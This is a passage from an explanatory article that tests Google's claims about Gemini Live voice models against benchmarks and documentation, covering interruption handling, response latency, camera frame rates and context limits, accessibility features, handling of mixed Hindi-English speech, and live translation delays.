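| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (December 2025) | 44.0% | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 72.3% | 0.96 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 74.3% | 2.99 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 1.18 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 91.9% | 1.35 s |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 94.5% | 0.39 s |
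| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 97.3% | 1.24 s |
| Raon SpeechChat | 86.2% | 0.04 s |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 98.9% | 8.83 s |

Google's models improved a lot in fifteen months. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Gemini Live users very likely still had on 26 August, fell short by about 26 to 28 points. Extended Thinking, which reached Gemini Live in September, fell short by about 8 points. Gemini 3.5 Live is not on the leaderboard. The measured improvement that best matches Barlow's claim therefore came with the 3.8 generation, about three weeks after the article.

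Gemini Live got the Extended Thinking variant of 3.8, which scored four points lower on turn-taking than the standard model. Both scored far higher than the March model.

A model could raise its combined score by getting better at waiting through pauses, without getting any better at handling interruptions. The four measures also don't cover background chatter, such as the friend or the television, so a score of 96% does not confirm Google DeepMind's claim about it.

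A full-duplex design doesn't guarantee a high score either. Moshi, an early full-duplex model from the French laboratory Kyutai, scored 61.0% and answered only 4.4% of the spoken reasoning questions correctly. GPT-Live-1 scored 94.9% or 97.3%, depending on its configuration, close to Gemini 3.8 Live. On these tests, a well-made system with a detector can match one that listens while it speaks. Longer, less orderly conversations might show a clearer difference.

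Results for interruptions alone show a failure that the combined score can hide. Wizwand's *Full-Duplex Speech Interaction on Full-Duplex-Bench User Interruption 1.5*, a collection of benchmark results dated April 2026, includes an unspecified version of Gemini. Gemini responded to the interruption in 33% of cases and returned to its earlier answer in 55%. GPT-4o Audio responded in 78% and returned to its earlier answer in 10%. In the train example, returning to the earlier answer would mean that the assistant keeps talking about platform 7 after the traveller asks for an earlier train. Without a version number, the figures are weak evidence about Gemini Live in August, but they show why an assistant needs to respond to the interruption as well as stop on time.

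People's preferences did not match the turn-taking scores. Artificial Analysis also has participants carry out the same voice task, such as booking a dental check-up, with two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo ratings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with high thinking and Gemini 3.8 Live both had 1063, while Gemini 4 Live had 949 and Extended Thinking had 927. Under the usual Elo formula, the 136-point gap means people would prefer the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to Extended Thinking in about 69% of direct comparisons.

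These votes cover the whole conversation, including the voice and the usefulness of the answers, so they don't refute the gain in turn-taking. But they suggest that users may not notice that gain, or may care more about something else. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its overall index in June, Full-Duplex-Bench made up a third of it. The current version leaves the test out, so a model can now rise in the overall ranking while its handling of interruptions gets worse.

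People also manage turns without speech, raising a hand or leaning forward when they want to speak and nodding when they want the other person to continue. *VideoFDB*, a benchmark from NVIDIA and the data company David AI, tests models on 11 kinds of nonverbal behaviour using 237 clips from real video calls. In its tests, current models systematically missed such signals. Gemini's live models also receive only one image per second, so a quick nod can fall between two images.

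### Why a fast start is a different achievement

Li and Crew (2026) promised faster audio in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. Google and Artificial Analysis both give a figure of 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live, and Artificial Analysis lists 1.18 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Live. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) pointed out in *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒* (2026) that the figure shows when the model starts to speak, not when it finishes a task.

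The 0.39-second figure probably doesn't cover the user's full wait either. 凤凰网 describes the measurement as starting when the model receives the request, and 0.39 seconds is shorter than the default silence wait of about 0.8 seconds. If both models use that default and neither figure includes it, the wait after the traveller's last word falls from about 2.0 seconds to 1.2. Users would certainly notice this 40% reduction, but it is smaller than the two-thirds reduction in the model figures alone.

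Time to first audio begins when the user has finished speaking. Handling an interruption begins when the user starts. The relevant delay is then:

time to stop = detecting the speech + informing the app + stopping playback

In the train example, this was 0.3 seconds. A model with a time to first audio of 0.39 seconds could still talk over the traveller for several seconds if the app didn't clear its queue. It could also stop immediately but fail to answer the question.

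Answering quickly and taking turns well can conflict. An assistant that waits for a shorter silence answers sooner but interrupts more often when the user pauses to think. The leaderboard shows no sign that faster models are better at turn-taking. Raon SpeechChat started after 0.04 seconds and scored 86.2%, while StepAudio 3 Realtime had the best turn-taking score and took almost nine seconds to start. Gemini 4 Live started three times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Live and scored 1.6 points lower.

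A slow reply harms a conversation even if the model handles turn-taking well. After several seconds of silence, many people will ask "Hello?", and the detector may treat that as another interruption and cancel the answer they were waiting for.

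## What can Gemini Live see, and how does it use it?

Barlow also claimed that the new model handled live visuals better. Gemini Live users had been able to share their camera or phone screen since spring 2025, so this claim, like the one about interruptions, was about an improvement to an existing feature. Google's live models receive a series of still pictures rather than continuous video.

### From the camera to the answer

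Suppose the traveller points the phone at the departure board and asks, "Which platform is that one on?" The app sends single images, or frames, from the camera's video to the server while it streams the traveller's voice. Google limits developers to one image per second and recommends 768 by 768 pixels.

The server turns both streams into tokens. Google's *Start and manage live sessions*, a guide that uses Gemini 3.8 Live in its examples, gives rates of 258 tokens per second for video and 25 for audio. At one image per second, each image becomes 258 tokens, and each audio token covers 40 milliseconds of sound. If the traveller's question lasts three seconds, the model receives about 774 tokens of images and 75 of speech. It processes them together, so it can connect "that one" with a line on the board.

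With screen sharing, the images show the phone's display instead of the camera view. Gemini Live may use different settings from those Google offers developers, but more detailed images still require more tokens.

Image size limits how much small print a model can read. If a printed timetable has 30 letters to a line and takes up a tenth of the picture's width, each line is about 77 pixels wide. That leaves fewer than three pixels per letter, which is too few for anyone to read. If the user moves closer until the timetable fills the picture, each letter gets about 26 pixels. A better model can't recover letters the image doesn't contain, but it can prompt the user to move the phone.

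### What one picture per second misses

If the traveller drops a bunch of keys from a height of 1.2 metres, they reach the ground in about half a second. For an event shorter than the gap between pictures, the chance that any picture shows it is:

chance = length of the event ÷ time between pictures

With one picture per second, there is about a 50% chance that the model receives an image of the keys in the air. That image wouldn't show whether they were falling or someone had thrown them upwards. The next image would show them on the ground, so the assistant could still help find them. It might also react to the clatter, because the sound reaches the model without gaps.

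Repeated movements can also mislead the model. Someone doing one jumping jack per second could be in the same position in every picture and appear to be standing still. An assistant relying on these images couldn't count the jumps or correct the person's technique.

Google warns developers that the Live API is unsuitable for tasks that involve fast-changing video, such as play-by-play commentary on high-speed sports. One picture per second is enough for a departure board, a recipe or the controls of a washing machine.

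### How quickly video fills the context window

A Live API session has a context window of 128,000 tokens. If the assistant's answers and any typed text are left aside, the time until the window is full is:

time to fill = window size ÷ (video tokens per second + audio tokens per second)

128,000 ÷ (258 + 25) = 128,000 ÷ 283 ≈ 452 seconds, or about 7.5 minutes

Google's *Provisioned Throughput for Gemini Live API*, a guide for businesses that reserve computing capacity, gives an example using an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Live. Ten seconds with the camera on produce 2,580 tokens of video and 250 of audio, so video accounts for 91% of the total. When the user then speaks for 40 seconds without the camera, the model processes 1,000 new audio tokens and the earlier 2,830 again. Reprocessing the earlier tokens lets the model answer questions about something the user showed it before, but the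 old video keeps using computing capacity.

Google's limits of two minutes with video and 15 minutes with sound alone are much shorter than these token rates imply. At 25 tokens per second, sound alone would take about 85 minutes to reach 128,000 tokens.

The limits probably date from a smaller window. In June 2025, Google's *Live API* listed a window of 32,000 tokens, which sound and video would fill in 113 seconds, close to two minutes. Sound alone would last about 21 minutes, and less once the assistant's own speech used some of the window. Google may have enlarged the window without updating the limits. Developers still have to plan for these limits, since Google says the server ends sessions that exceed them unless the app uses compression.

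The number of tokens per image also depends on the resolution setting. For Gemini 3 models, Google's *Media resolution* lists defaults of 70 tokens per video frame and 1,120 per still image. At high resolution, it lists 280 tokens per video frame, four times the default. The live models may use different rates.

| Contents of the session | Tokens per second | Time to fill 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
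| Sound alone | 25 | 85 minutes |
| Sound and images of 70 tokens | 95 | 22 minutes |
| Sound and images of 258 tokens, the documented live rate | 283 | 7.5 minutes |
| Sound and images of 280 tokens | 305 | 7 minutes |
| Sound and images of 1,120 tokens | 1,145 | 1.9 minutes |

The last row could also explain the two-minute limit, because apps send the Live API separate still images. But that explanation conflicts with the documented rate of 258 tokens and doesn't account for the limit for sound alone.

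An outside measurement roughly confirms the Gemini 3 rates for uploaded video. According to the GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash*, a 30-minute news broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high resolution. That is about 106 and 311 tokens per second, slightly above the table's 95 and 305.

### What the assistant loses in a long session

Compression lets a session continue past these limits, but the model loses some of what it received. According to Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, the server starts compressing by default when the window is 80% full and reduces the contents to half that amount. It discards or summarises the oldest turns and keeps the developer's instructions.

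At 283 tokens per second, the server would first compress the session after about six minutes and keep roughly the last three minutes. If the traveller showed the assistant a locker number at the start and asked about it seven minutes later, the picture would probably be gone. The assistant could still give the number if someone had said it aloud more recently or the server had included it in a summary.

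Developers can choose other values, and a poor choice can leave the model with very little recent context. One of Google's code samples starts compression at 10,000 tokens and keeps only 512, which is about 20 seconds of sound or less than two seconds of sound and video. A camera assistant that used these settings could lose its record of an object almost as soon as the user turned away from it.

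Google warns that if compression is off and the history exceeds the limit, the model may slow down or hallucinate, presenting invented details as fact. The server may also end the session.

### Answering, keeping track and speaking up

Gemini's live models gained three visual abilities at different times: answering a question about a picture, keeping track of a scene, and deciding when to comment on it. An assistant can have the first without the others.

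| Ability | Example at the station | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about the view | The traveller asks which platform the board shows | Camera sharing in spring 2025, before Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
| Keeping track of the view over time | The traveller asks what an earlier sign said | Also before Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, within the limits of the context window |
| Speaking up when the view changes | The assistant points out a new platform number without a question | Gemini 4 Live, as a preview for developers |

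The model needs only the latest pictures to answer a question about the present view, but it also needs earlier ones to keep track of a scene over time. Google Research used the Live API for this in StreetReaderAI, a prototype that describes Google's Street View photographs to blind and low-vision people. Users can ask about their current view, past views and the surrounding area. But Street View photographs don't change while the user is looking at them, so the prototype is only limited evidence that a model can follow a moving scene.

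It is hard to tell how much the September models improved on this. Google DeepMind says its 3.8 generation uses visual input to "grasp deeper context during conversations", which suggests more relevant answers rather than a new visual ability. Measurements of Gemini 3.8 Live show the better handling of interruptions that Barlow described, but there is no comparable figure for live visuals.

Gemini 4 Live, which Google released on 2 December, added what Li and Crew call proactive video. The model monitors a camera or screen and speaks when something changes, even if nobody has asked a question. Developers can switch it on in Google AI Studio or use a preview in the Live API, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). Google described it as a feature for developers, so people who got Gemini 4 Live in the Gemini app that day probably could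 not use it there.

Proactive video lets the model start talking without any speech from the user. The similarly named proactive audio does nearly the opposite, letting the model stay silent after someone has spoken.

Deciding when to speak is difficult because most changes in a camera picture don't matter. At one image per second, ten minutes of video contain 600 images. A model that wrongly commented on 1% of them would disturb the user six times. A stricter model would make fewer needless remarks but could miss the change of platform. Google DeepMind promises that Gemini 4 Live will "chime in only when helpful". A useful test of that promise would have to count both needless remarks and missed changes.

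Smart glasses are an obvious use for proactive video because their camera points where the wearer is looking. ITmedia NEWS's *Google、音声対話モデル「Gemini 4 Live」発表 応答開始まで0.39秒に 70以上の言語の同時通訳モデルも* (2026) reports that glasses with Gemini 4 Live will go on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December. They will have a camera assistant, but ITmedia NEWS does not say whether it will speak without being asked.

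### Guided Vision and the work with Aira

Google has developed much of this technology with Aira, a service that connects blind and low-vision people with human interpreters who describe what the user's camera shows. An AI system could do some of this work at any hour, but its mistakes could be dangerous for someone who can't check the description.

The partners began with a research prototype called the Visual Interpreter, which Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* says responds to changes in the scene, for example by describing what comes into view as the camera moves. Aira built the prototype into its own app and had human visual interpreters supervise the sessions for safety. In these trials, the prototype did something close to what proactive video later offered developers.

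Braille Monitor (2025), the magazine of the US National Federation of the Blind, described the trial in July. People used the system to identify objects, assemble furniture and find their way around complex indoor spaces such as airports. It could also track where items were, which helped with misplaced keys. The trial excluded outdoor navigation for safety and because of the system's technical limits. A human agent from Aira was silently present during sessions. Testers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders could learn little about the mistakes they encountered.

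Gemini Live users got a related feature, Guided Vision, on 1 October 2026. It describes the surroundings in real time, answers follow-up questions and tells the user how to adjust the camera, with instructions such as pan right, tilt down or step back (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*). People can use it to read tiny labels, find a dropped earbud or match the colours of their clothes.

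The spoken camera instructions can guide people who can't see the screen. Google's earlier visual guidance, available in Gemini Live since 2025, highlights objects on the screen, which is of little use to them. The instructions also get more out of the existing model, because a label in the middle of a close-up gives it far more detail than the same label at the edge of a wide view.

Guided Vision works on phones with Android 9 or newer wherever Gemini Live is available. Users can switch it on in Gemini's settings, in Android's accessibility menu or through TalkBack, Android's screen reader. Google says that more than 1,000 of Aira's testers helped develop Guided Vision, but that figure doesn't measure how often its descriptions were right. Keverenge doesn't name the model behind the feature. Gemini Live had begun using Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking two weeks earlier, so Guided Vision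 probably ran on that model at launch.

Keverenge warns users not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation or obstacle detection, or as a replacement for a white cane. The delays alone justify this advice. The model receives one image per second, so up to a second can pass before it gets a picture of a new obstacle. Even if it then started to speak after 0.39 seconds, the figure for Gemini 4 Live, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second could already have covered almost two metres, and would still have to hear the warning and react to it.

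Aira is now testing a prototype that uses Gemini 4 Live's proactive video. Google DeepMind says the pilot runs alongside human interpreters, as the earlier trial did. Guided Vision has no such supervision. That may be why its warning covers all navigation, while the 2025 testers could use the prototype inside airports.

### Pictures beside a spoken answer

An assistant may be able to show pictures without understanding the ones it receives. Visual input is what the user shows the model through the camera or screen, while visual output is what the app displays with its answer, such as the maps and weather cards Google added to the Gemini app in May 2026.

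Google announced more visual output for Search Live together with Gemini 4 Live. Text and pictures will appear on the screen while the assistant speaks, and the user can keep talking while looking at them. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*, quotes Google's examples, which are product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions. Google planned to release the feature worldwide over the following weeks.

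A part of Search Live other than the live model probably finds or generates these pictures and places them beside the answer. ITmedia NEWS, citing Google's model card, reports that Gemini 4 Live accepts sound, images, video and text but produces only sound and text. Search Live's answers could therefore become richer without the model getting better at understanding what the camera shows.

### How reliable is it?

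Most of the scores Google used to promote its recent live models concern speech. Google reported that Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on Tau Voice v2 with high thinking, compared with 65.1% for Gemini 3.8 Live. This benchmark measures how well voice agents complete tasks, so the gain doesn't show that the new model reads signs or recognises objects more accurately. The turn-taking scores from Artificial Analysis don't measure vision either.

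The VideoFDB benchmark tests live video, but only for nonverbal signals such as nods. It gives no error rate for labels, signs or household objects, and a model that misses a nod could still read a departure board perfectly.

Google's documentation suggests users should expect several kinds of error. These errors have different causes, and a new model would not fix all of them.

| Error | Likely cause | What the user can try |
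|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses a quick movement | No image shows the movement | Repeat it slowly or hold the position |
| It misreads small print | The letters cover too few pixels | Move the camera closer |
| It can't answer a question about an earlier view | The server has removed the old images | Show the object again |
| It describes something that isn't there | The model misinterprets the image or the context window is too full | Ask again from another angle or start a new session |

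Reviewers could separate some of these causes by showing the model the same object twice, once through the live camera and once as a sharp photograph. If the model recognised the object only in the photograph, the problem would probably be the camera images rather than the model's recognition. Without this check, a reviewer could easily credit the model for an improvement that came from steadier hands or better light.

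### What Google stores

According to Google's developer documentation, its platform for businesses stores the user's text, audio and video and the model's answers for up to 24 hours so that an app can resume a live session after the connection drops. Session resumption is off by default. Businesses can protect the stored data with their own encryption keys if they run the service in Google's US or EU cloud regions, but not in its global region.

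The period depends on which service the developer uses. Google gives two hours for the Gemini Developer API and 24 hours for the business platform. It also gives about ten minutes for reconnecting after a dropped connection. According to its guide for businesses, the server then discards the session's state, but the same guide inconsistently says that developers can resume a session within 24 hours. It is safer for users of such an app to assume that the longer period applies.

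These rules cover Google's copy of sessions in products that other companies build, and those companies could also keep their own recordings. In the 2025 Aira trial, testers had to agree to share their session data with both Aira and Google. The developer rules don't establish how long Google keeps camera pictures or recordings from Gemini Live, so users of the Gemini app can't rely on the two-hour or 24-hour limits.

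## How does Gemini Live cope with several languages in one conversation?

Barlow also wrote that the new model handled mixed languages better. One of the article's two headlines, TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade*, mentioned only "multiple languages". That phrase can mean four different things, and a model may do one of them well and another badly.

| Ability | Example at the station | What the system has to do |
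|---|---|---|
| Support for many languages | The traveller speaks only Hindi | Understand and speak one language at a time |
| Detecting a change | The traveller asks one question in Hindi and the next in English | Notice the new language without a change of settings |
| Code-switching within a sentence | The traveller starts a question in Hindi and finishes it in English | Follow both languages at once |
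| Translation between two people | The traveller speaks Hindi and the ticket clerk speaks English | Repeat each person's words in the other's language instead of answering them |

Code-switching means switching languages within a conversation or a sentence. Many bilingual people do it without noticing. A switch between two questions usually comes with a pause, but a switch mid-sentence gives the system no warning.

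In the Taiwanese summary of the TechRadar article, 何 wrote that the model could mix several languages in real time and was no longer limited to one. This describes switching between languages, probably within a sentence, rather than translating. But Gemini Live had not been limited to one language since 2024, and Google was already advertising support for phrases that mix languages to developers in mid-2025.

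A new model could therefore have improved on mixed speech only by making fewer mistakes. It is hard to tell whether the September models did so, because Google DeepMind didn't list handling mixed languages among their abilities and Audio MultiChallenge uses only English conversations.

### Which model supports how many languages?

Google gives a different language count for each of its audio models, and news reports easily confuse them.

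| Model | Task | Google's count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Talks with the user; ran Gemini Live in August 2026 | More than 90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Translates speech into speech | More than 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Turns speech into text | More than 85 |

Only the count of more than 90 applies to Gemini Live in August, and Google's specifications for app developers put it at just 24.

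The other two models support almost the same number of languages, although their counts are further apart. The table in Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, a guide to Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, has 78 entries. It lists Portuguese twice, for Brazil and Portugal, and Chinese twice, for two ways of writing it, which leaves 76 languages. For Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Google's *Audio transcription* gives the figure as "85+ locales", meaning languages as people use them in a particular region. Its table has 84 entries, including four for English, two of which are Indian English. Bengali, Portuguese, Punjabi and Spanish appear twice each, so the table covers 77 languages.

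The two lists also differ in which languages they include. Urdu, Albanian and Zulu are available for translation but not transcription, while Maltese, Assamese and Lingala are available only for transcription. Hindi and English are on both lists.

The number of languages a model supports doesn't show how well it handles combinations of them. A model may understand Hindi and English very well separately and still make mistakes when a speaker switches between them. Seventy languages form 2,415 pairs (70 × 69 ÷ 2), which explains why Google could promise more than 2,000 combinations when it announced Live Translate for its video meetings.

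### A question that starts in Hindi and ends in English

Suppose the traveller asks, "Kal subah airport jaana hai, which train should I take?" The Hindi part means "I have to go to the airport tomorrow morning". "Kal" can mean "tomorrow" or "yesterday", and here the listener can tell which from the verb, "jaana hai".

A speech-to-text program that someone has set to English looks for English words that match the sounds. It might produce this invented transcript:

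"Call Suba airport Jana hey, which train should I take?"

The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Four of the ten words are wrong, so the error rate is 40%. The transcript still includes the airport and the train, but not the time of the journey. A language model that receives only this text could suggest a train for today, or offer to call someone named Suba.

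A program set to Hindi might instead write the English words by their sound in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. If the correct transcript has those words in Latin letters, "airport" and the last five words count as errors, and the word error rate rises to 60%. But a reader who knows both languages could still understand the whole question, and a language model probably could too, so a higher error rate doesn't always mean a less useful transcript of mixed speech.

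A transcription program that isn't set to one language can choose words from both languages a user is mixing. Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API* describes how the streaming version of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe sends provisional text while the user is talking and final text when the user pauses. The provisional text might begin with "call". If the user then says "subah", Hindi becomes much more likely, and the model can change "call" to "kal".

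Developers who use Gemini 3.5 Transcribe can leave the language setting empty, in which case the model detects the language itself and follows changes between and within sentences. If they know the language in advance, Google recommends naming it because this improves accuracy. The setting makes the model favour a language but doesn't necessarily exclude the others, so the model's mistakes may be milder than those in the invented transcript. Still, naming English could make transcription worse for someone who mixes it with Hindi, even though it helps someone who speaks only English.

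Google also describes the model's language detection as "utterance-based". An utterance is a continuous stretch of speech, such as the traveller's whole question. The model may therefore label the question as Hindi even if its transcript correctly contains both languages. An app that used this label to choose the language of its reply would ignore the English half.

With native audio, Gemini Live can avoid choosing a transcription language, so a garbled transcript doesn't prove that the assistant misunderstood the question. The model must still choose a language for its answer. Hindi, English or a mixture would all be reasonable here, and the user may have to say which to use.

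### What the accuracy tests leave out

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has good scores on several tests, but none of them measures mixed sentences.

| Test | Live speech | Recorded speech | What people say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 4.0% | 2.6% | Requests to voice agents, parliamentary speeches and company calls |
| FLEURS | 5.50% | 5.04% | Sentences read aloud in selected languages |
| Superwhisper | Not listed | 8.2% | Eight sets of recordings, including meetings and audiobooks |

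A rate of 4.0% means about one error in every 25 words. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test on about eight hours of audio. Requests to voice agents count for half of the result, and parliamentary speeches and company calls count for a quarter each. The speeches come from the English part of a larger collection, the published samples are all in English, and the program that standardizes spelling works on English text. The two headline figures therefore measure how well the model transcribes English.

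They are competitive but not the best. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an error rate of 3.6% on live speech for Scribe v2 Realtime, a model from the voice company ElevenLabs. The version for recordings had an error rate of 2.3% earlier in the year, compared with 4.2% for OpenAI's popular Whisper Large v3, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since adjusted its scoring, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

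The FLEURS results come from Google DeepMind's *AI transcription*. FLEURS contains recordings in about a hundred languages, but Google DeepMind used only "a set of top languages and locales", which it doesn't name on that page. The average may be far too optimistic for less common languages. Each recording is in a single language, so the test covers support for many languages but not code-switching. The speakers are also reading sentences aloud, so they rarely hesitate or change their minds.

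Superwhisper's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (2026) shows how much the error rate depends on the recording. Superwhisper, which makes a dictation app, tested the model the day after its release. The error rate was 4.0% for audiobook recordings, 9.1% for spontaneous English and 10.7% for meetings. A traveller speaking in a noisy station will probably get worse results than someone reading a book aloud in a quiet room, and mixing Hindi and English may add more errors.

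An average can also hide a serious weakness. In an invented example, 5% of the words in a recording are next to a change of language. The model gets 30% of those words wrong but only 3% of the others:

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.35%

The total looks almost as good as the score from Artificial Analysis, although the model fails on nearly a third of the words around each change of language. A useful test would count those words separately and accept more than one spelling of a word such as "airport", which Hindi speakers use every day and may write in Devanagari or Latin script.

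Other tests of speech recognition have a similar gap. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of more than 60 systems on 11 datasets, criticises the field for relying on short English recordings. It adds separate tracks for other languages and for long recordings. These are improvements, but each recording in a multilingual track can still be in just one language.

The weaknesses of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the dialogue model that Gemini Live used in August, are only vaguely documented. Its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations and has no separate warning about accents or changes of language.

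### Translating before the speaker has finished

The traveller and the ticket clerk need an interpreter rather than an assistant. If the traveller asks the clerk which platform to use, an interpreter should only translate the question, while an assistant should answer it. Google therefore offers Gemini 3.5 Live Translate separately from its dialogue models. It accepts only audio and doesn't support instructions from the developer.

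Google's dialogue models wait for the end of a turn. If the traveller speaks for 10 seconds and the system then waits for 0.8 seconds of silence, a turn-by-turn translation can't begin until 10.8 seconds have passed. If the translation takes as long as the original, the clerk hears the end of it after 20.8 seconds.

A continuous translator starts translating while the traveller is still talking. In Google's tests, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate produced its first sound after 3.2 seconds and stayed about 4 seconds behind the speaker. The clerk would hear the end after a little more than 14 seconds and could reply almost seven seconds sooner. That makes a large difference when both people need the interpreter for every reply. The transport company Grab is testing the model for calls between drivers and passengers, who make more than 10 million voice calls a month through its service, according to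 Google.

Live interpreting is difficult because languages put words in different orders. Suppose the traveller says, "Hum kal subah airport nahin jaayenge". Word for word, this is "we tomorrow morning airport not will-go", or "We won't go to the airport tomorrow morning" in normal English. The interpreter can say "We" immediately, but it has to hear almost the whole Hindi sentence before it knows what comes next.

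In this invented timetable, each Hindi word takes half a second to say. The interpreter needs another half second to translate a word, and half a second to say each English word, with "to the" counted as one word.

| English word | Hindi word ends | English word starts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| won't | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 0.5 s |
| go | 3.0 s | 3.5 s | 0.5 s |
| airport | 2.0 s | 4.5 s | 2.5 s |
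| tomorrow | 1.0 s | 5.0 s | 4.0 s |
| morning | 1.5 s | 5.5 s | 4.0 s |

The average delay is 2 seconds, mostly because "tomorrow morning" moves to the end. A shorter delay can be a sign of a worse translation. An interpreter that kept the original word order would average only half a second, but the clerk would hear "We tomorrow morning airport not go".

A continuous interpreter also can't take back what it has said, whereas provisional text on a screen can change from "call" to "kal". If the interpreter guesses the verb too early and gets it wrong, it has to correct itself aloud or leave the mistake.

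Models can learn this timing from examples that link each spoken word to its translation. Google Research's *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* explains how the company prepared such examples for an earlier system. Its engineers transcribed recordings, matched the text to the exact times in the audio and used a program to translate the text. They discarded recordings they couldn't match. They also filtered the audio so each recording contained a single speaker of the source language, which may have removed a lot of naturally mixed speech. Google might have prepared the data for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate differently, but the method shows why a model that translates well could have had little training on code-switching.

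### Where Gemini 3.5 Live Translate has trouble

In its August model card, Google DeepMind warns that the model's language detection can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid changes of language. Non-native accents and rapid changes are common among people who mix languages. The developer guide gives Spanish and Portuguese as an example of similar languages.

In the same guide, but not in the model card, Google says these problems should affect only the transcript of the original speech, and that the language codes and the translation should still be accurate. This is possible if the model translates the sound directly and produces the transcript separately. But it is odd to expect accurate language codes from a model that has trouble detecting languages, and Google gives no error rate to support the claim.

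A mistake in detection could also matter because, by default, the model stays silent when someone already speaks the language it is translating into. The guide doesn't cover sentences that contain both languages, but if the traveller asks the mixed question about the train and the clerk needs English, the model might translate the Hindi half and leave out the English half. The clerk would then miss the English half if headphones blocked the traveller's voice. Developers can make the model repeat speech that is already in the target language, although Google warns that background noise may then distort the result.

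Developers have reported other problems on Google's forum. One developer set the model to translate into Spanish but sometimes got English (*gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview intermittently outputs English instead of configured target language*). Another found that the spoken translation often lost its last words even when the written one was complete (*gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*). In the traveller's sentence, those words would be "tomorrow morning", and the clerk might conclude that the trip to the airport was cancelled.

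The model also tries to imitate the speaker's voice, but this can go wrong after long pauses or when several people speak in quick succession. A team that translates 60- to 90-minute church services from Spanish into English wrote in its *Field report* that the voice drifted during a session. If the voice gets stuck in a conversation between two people, it could be hard to tell who said what. These forum posts describe individual projects and don't show how common the faults are.

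### The live translation option in Gemini Live

Six days after TechRadar's article, Android Authority found a new option called "Turn on live translation" in Gemini Live's own voice settings, just below the choice of voices (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier*). In Android Authority's test, Gemini Live detected Hindi, translated it into English and showed captions on the screen as the conversation continued.

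The test shows that the option worked on at least one device. Keverenge gave no error rate, delay or number of sentences, and didn't say whether the speaker mixed Hindi with English. The feature was reaching users gradually, and some phones didn't have it yet.

This option translates between languages, so it differs from the language upgrade that Barlow described, which was about mixing them. A user who says half a sentence in Hindi normally wants to get an answer rather than have the question translated into English.

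Keverenge didn't name the model behind the option. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate is an obvious candidate, because Google released it in June for this task. If Gemini Live uses it, the app presumably has to switch back to the dialogue model before the user can ask a question or use a tool.

### What Gemini 4 Live Translate changed

Gemini 4 Live Translate, the successor that Google released on 2 December, starts sooner and translates better, but it delivers the average word later. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) took these results from Google DeepMind's evaluation:

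| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first translated sound | 3.20 s | 1.83 s |
| Average delay per word | 4.00 s | 4.81 s |
| Translation quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The first sound comes 43% sooner, which *グーグル、音声AIモデル「Gemini 4 Live」など発表* (2026), from the Japanese site ケータイ Watch, rounded to about half. But the delay per word grew by 20%. Google measures this delay from the end of an original word to the start of its translation, as in the timetable above, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026). With a long announcement, the clerk would therefore hear the translation begin 1.4 seconds sooner than before but hear its last words about 0.8 seconds later.

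These results would make sense if the new model says a safe first word early and then waits for more context. Google reports better translations between languages with very different word orders, such as English and Hindi, where a good translation has to move words further from their original places. However, the evaluation doesn't establish that this caused the longer delay.

The quality score comes from a program that finds and classifies translation errors. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the words are right, and users can't easily tell how noticeable the improvement will be. The 1.83 seconds isn't comparable to the 0.39 seconds that Google advertises for Gemini 4 Live, because the translator's delay is measured from when the speaker begins to talk, while the dialogue model answers after the speaker has finished.

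Google tested 1,500 pieces of speech in 12 combinations of languages, including English to Hindi, English to Japanese and German to English. The new model still supports more than 70 languages, according to GadgetBond's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate with 3x faster audio* (2026). If each can be translated into every other, there are at least 4,830 combinations, of which Google tested about 0.25%. Those 12 probably include some of the most popular combinations, but someone who needs to translate between Zulu and Icelandic can't rely on these averages.

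## Can Gemini Live do other tasks while it talks?

Barlow wrote in TechRadar that Gemini 3.5 Live would be better at triggering background tools. Barlow called this a big step forward, mistakenly believing that Gemini Live couldn't use tools at all. Gemini Live already worked with Calendar, Keep and Tasks, and in March 2026 Wu and Ding had promoted its voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, partly for how well it used tools.

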